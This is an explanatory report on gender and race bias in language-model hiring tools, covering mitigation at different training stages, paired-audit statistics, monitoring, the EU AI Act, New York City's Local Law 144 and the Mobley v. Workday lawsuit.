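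Reducing bias early may sometimes have a lasting effect. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues trained a model to reduce bias in one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further steps to reduce bias. Bias was still somewhat lower on the second task. Kaneko and colleagues found that bias returned in the seven models they tested, and they object that the earlier study tested only one model.

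### Changing the product

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, since anyone who uses a model can write them. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models, in Japanese, to disregard each applicant's name and gender and to consider only skills, experience and achievements. Female names had an average advantage of 0.16 points out of 10 without the instruction and 0.14 with it, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. In Llama 3.3, the advantage became significant only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

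Replacing the names with a placeholder almost removed the advantage, but this was inevitable because it made the male and female versions identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender, such as hobbies and club memberships, so removing names would probably achieve less. The placeholder also seems to have triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, which would explain why it refused so many requests. An employer whose system treated a refusal as a rejection would lose those applicants.

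Blocking a query prevents a biased answer, but developers find it hard to choose which queries to block. In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from drawing any people because it had drawn some historical figures wrongly. A narrower correction would have kept the harmless pictures, but narrow corrections miss similar requests, as when correcting the search results for "CEO" left those for "CEO United States" biased.

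Human reviewers can catch an offensive picture or a summary that leaves out an illness. They are less likely to notice a small gap in hiring decisions, because they would have to see the same applicant under another name. Reviewers who see only a shortlist can't help applicants the model has already left out.

### Which stage matters most?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to start in pre-training, because stereotypes appear early and post-training leaves most of them in place. Steed and colleagues conclude that the data for the final task matter more than the bias in the pre-trained model. The hiring audits suggest that post-training can reverse a bias. These findings come from different measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict.

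Steed and colleagues measured errors in a finished classifier by dividing, for each occupation, the share of women it identified correctly by the share of men. They then used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to compare two possible causes of bias: the task's training data and the pre-trained model. A 10% increase in women's share of the task's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Even when they skipped pre-training and started from random values, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same (a correlation of 0.93).

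Steed and colleagues balanced the task data by giving each occupation equal numbers of male and female biographies, but the bias hardly changed. In a second task, detecting rude comments on Wikipedia, they deleted all the training comments that mentioned certain groups. The pre-trained model still classed the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had seen people use the word as an insult on the web. The usual pattern of bias disappeared only in a model without pre-training.

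Pre-training therefore mattered in this study too. The counts in the task data predicted which groups would do worse, but changing the counts didn't erase what the model had already learned or affect how the biographies described people. A dataset with equal numbers of male and female surgeons may still describe the two differently.

The hiring results are also compatible with both conclusions, because post-training can favour a whole group without changing which jobs the model associates with that group. Suppose a pre-trained model gives men 2 extra points when they apply to be mechanics and women 2 extra points when they apply to be nurses, and post-training then adds 3 points to every woman's score.

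| | Mechanic | Nurse | Average gap | Difference between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Men ahead by 2 | Women ahead by 2 | None | 4 points |
| After post-training | Women ahead by 1 | Women ahead by 5 | Women ahead by 3 | 4 points |

A hiring audit would correctly show that post-training had created a preference for women, while a bias test comparing the two jobs would also correctly show that the stereotype was unchanged. Olmo 3's stories about workers showed a similar combination.

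The best place to start depends on whether a company trains its own model. A company that trains a classifier on its own records should examine those records first, although balancing them may not be enough. A company that uses a finished chatbot has no task data to correct and depends on how the developer trained the model. The case for reducing bias during pre-training is strongest for general models, because people use them in ways the developer can't foresee. But Yahia and colleagues measured preferences between sentences, so their evidence doesn't show that a change in pre-training would alter a hiring decision.

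### Testing the product on its real task

Since improvements carry over so unreliably, an employer needs to test the whole product with its own job adverts, instructions, settings and cut-off. In a paired audit, only the pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's applicant succeeds, and c the number in which only the second group's applicant does, Gao and colleagues calculate

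χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the name made no difference on average, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. For race in GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives 186.

Small gaps require many more pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, an auditor needs roughly

pairs = 7.85 × D / G²

where D is the share of pairs with different decisions and G is the gap. If decisions differ in 5% of pairs, a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 980 pairs to detect, and a gap of half a point about 15,700.

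Staff time probably costs far more than the model's fees. The larger of those two audits would need 31,400 requests, which would cost about $94 if each used 1,000 tokens at an assumed price of $3 per million. Having the model write out its reasoning would raise that figure. Staff have to write realistic applications, check that a new name doesn't change anything else about them, and repeat the work for other traits such as age and disability.

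The employer should also repeat the audit after each change of model. Among OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names (by 0.61 percentage points), and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An audit of GPT-3.5-turbo would therefore have given the wrong result for both later models. New instructions or a new cut-off can also change the outcome.

Some differences between audits will be random. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a setting meant to make answers repeatable, yet 17% of the pairs that were identical once the names were removed received different scores. An auditor should therefore submit some identical applications to measure how much scores vary by chance.

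### Monitoring who gets selected

A paired audit can show only how the product reacts to the signals the auditor changes. To find other problems, the employer has to record whom the product selects and compare selection rates across groups. A gap in these rates doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in experience, but it shows where to investigate.

Auditors can invent the race and age of imaginary applicants, but monitoring requires this information about real people. Employers can ask applicants for it, although some will refuse, and guessing from names would put many people in the wrong group. Employers also need to keep the answers from the model and recruiters. An employer that deletes every mention of race, sex and age to prevent discrimination cannot check whether this worked unless it keeps a separate record.

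### What European law examines

The EU's AI Act covers data, models and outcomes, but it addresses data most directly. It classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, and developers will have to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended use. Developers must also look for biases in these data that are likely to cause illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. These requirements go much further than the summaries of training data that the Act requires for general-purpose models. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model can usually inspect only the data it adds or uses for testing, not the web data the model was trained on.

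These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

EU data protection law restricts the use of information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it harder to check for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act, as first adopted, therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use such information when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, and when other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must limit access to the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems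 and models. Sex and age are not on the restricted list, so developers don't need this permission to check for bias by sex or age.

### What New York City's law examines

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use an automated hiring tool to have had an independent auditor test its outcomes within the past year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

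If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a problem for employers with stricter cut-offs. In the earlier example of two groups with slightly different average scores, the ratio of their pass rates was above four-fifths at the median but below four-fifths when only the top 1% got through.

The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective.

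### The Workday case

Under a principle in US discrimination law called disparate impact, a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants argue that this principle applies to software that many large employers use to screen applications.

Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California law and a federal disability claim to continue, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. Race and age claims were already part of the case. Gao and colleagues describe the ruling more broadly, writing that a judge decided in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims about Black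 applicants, women and older workers. The lawsuit was still a proposed class action, and the judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications.

The ruling still matters for software companies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under California law for what it does in the state, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. The disability claim concerns indirect signals, such as employment gaps that may reflect an illness. Deleting diagnoses from applications would not remove those signals.

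The applicants have had trouble obtaining evidence. In May 2026, another judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data private because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday also didn't have to supply its customers' applicant data, because the judge found that Workday did not control it. A company can therefore test its product for bias and withhold the results from people who say the product harmed them. The judge did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

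More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November, the company asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, and opposed the proposed class action on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data contained no ages.

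The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If nobody recorded the applicants' ages or whether the software scored them, even full access to the model and its training data would not show who lost an interview because of the software.
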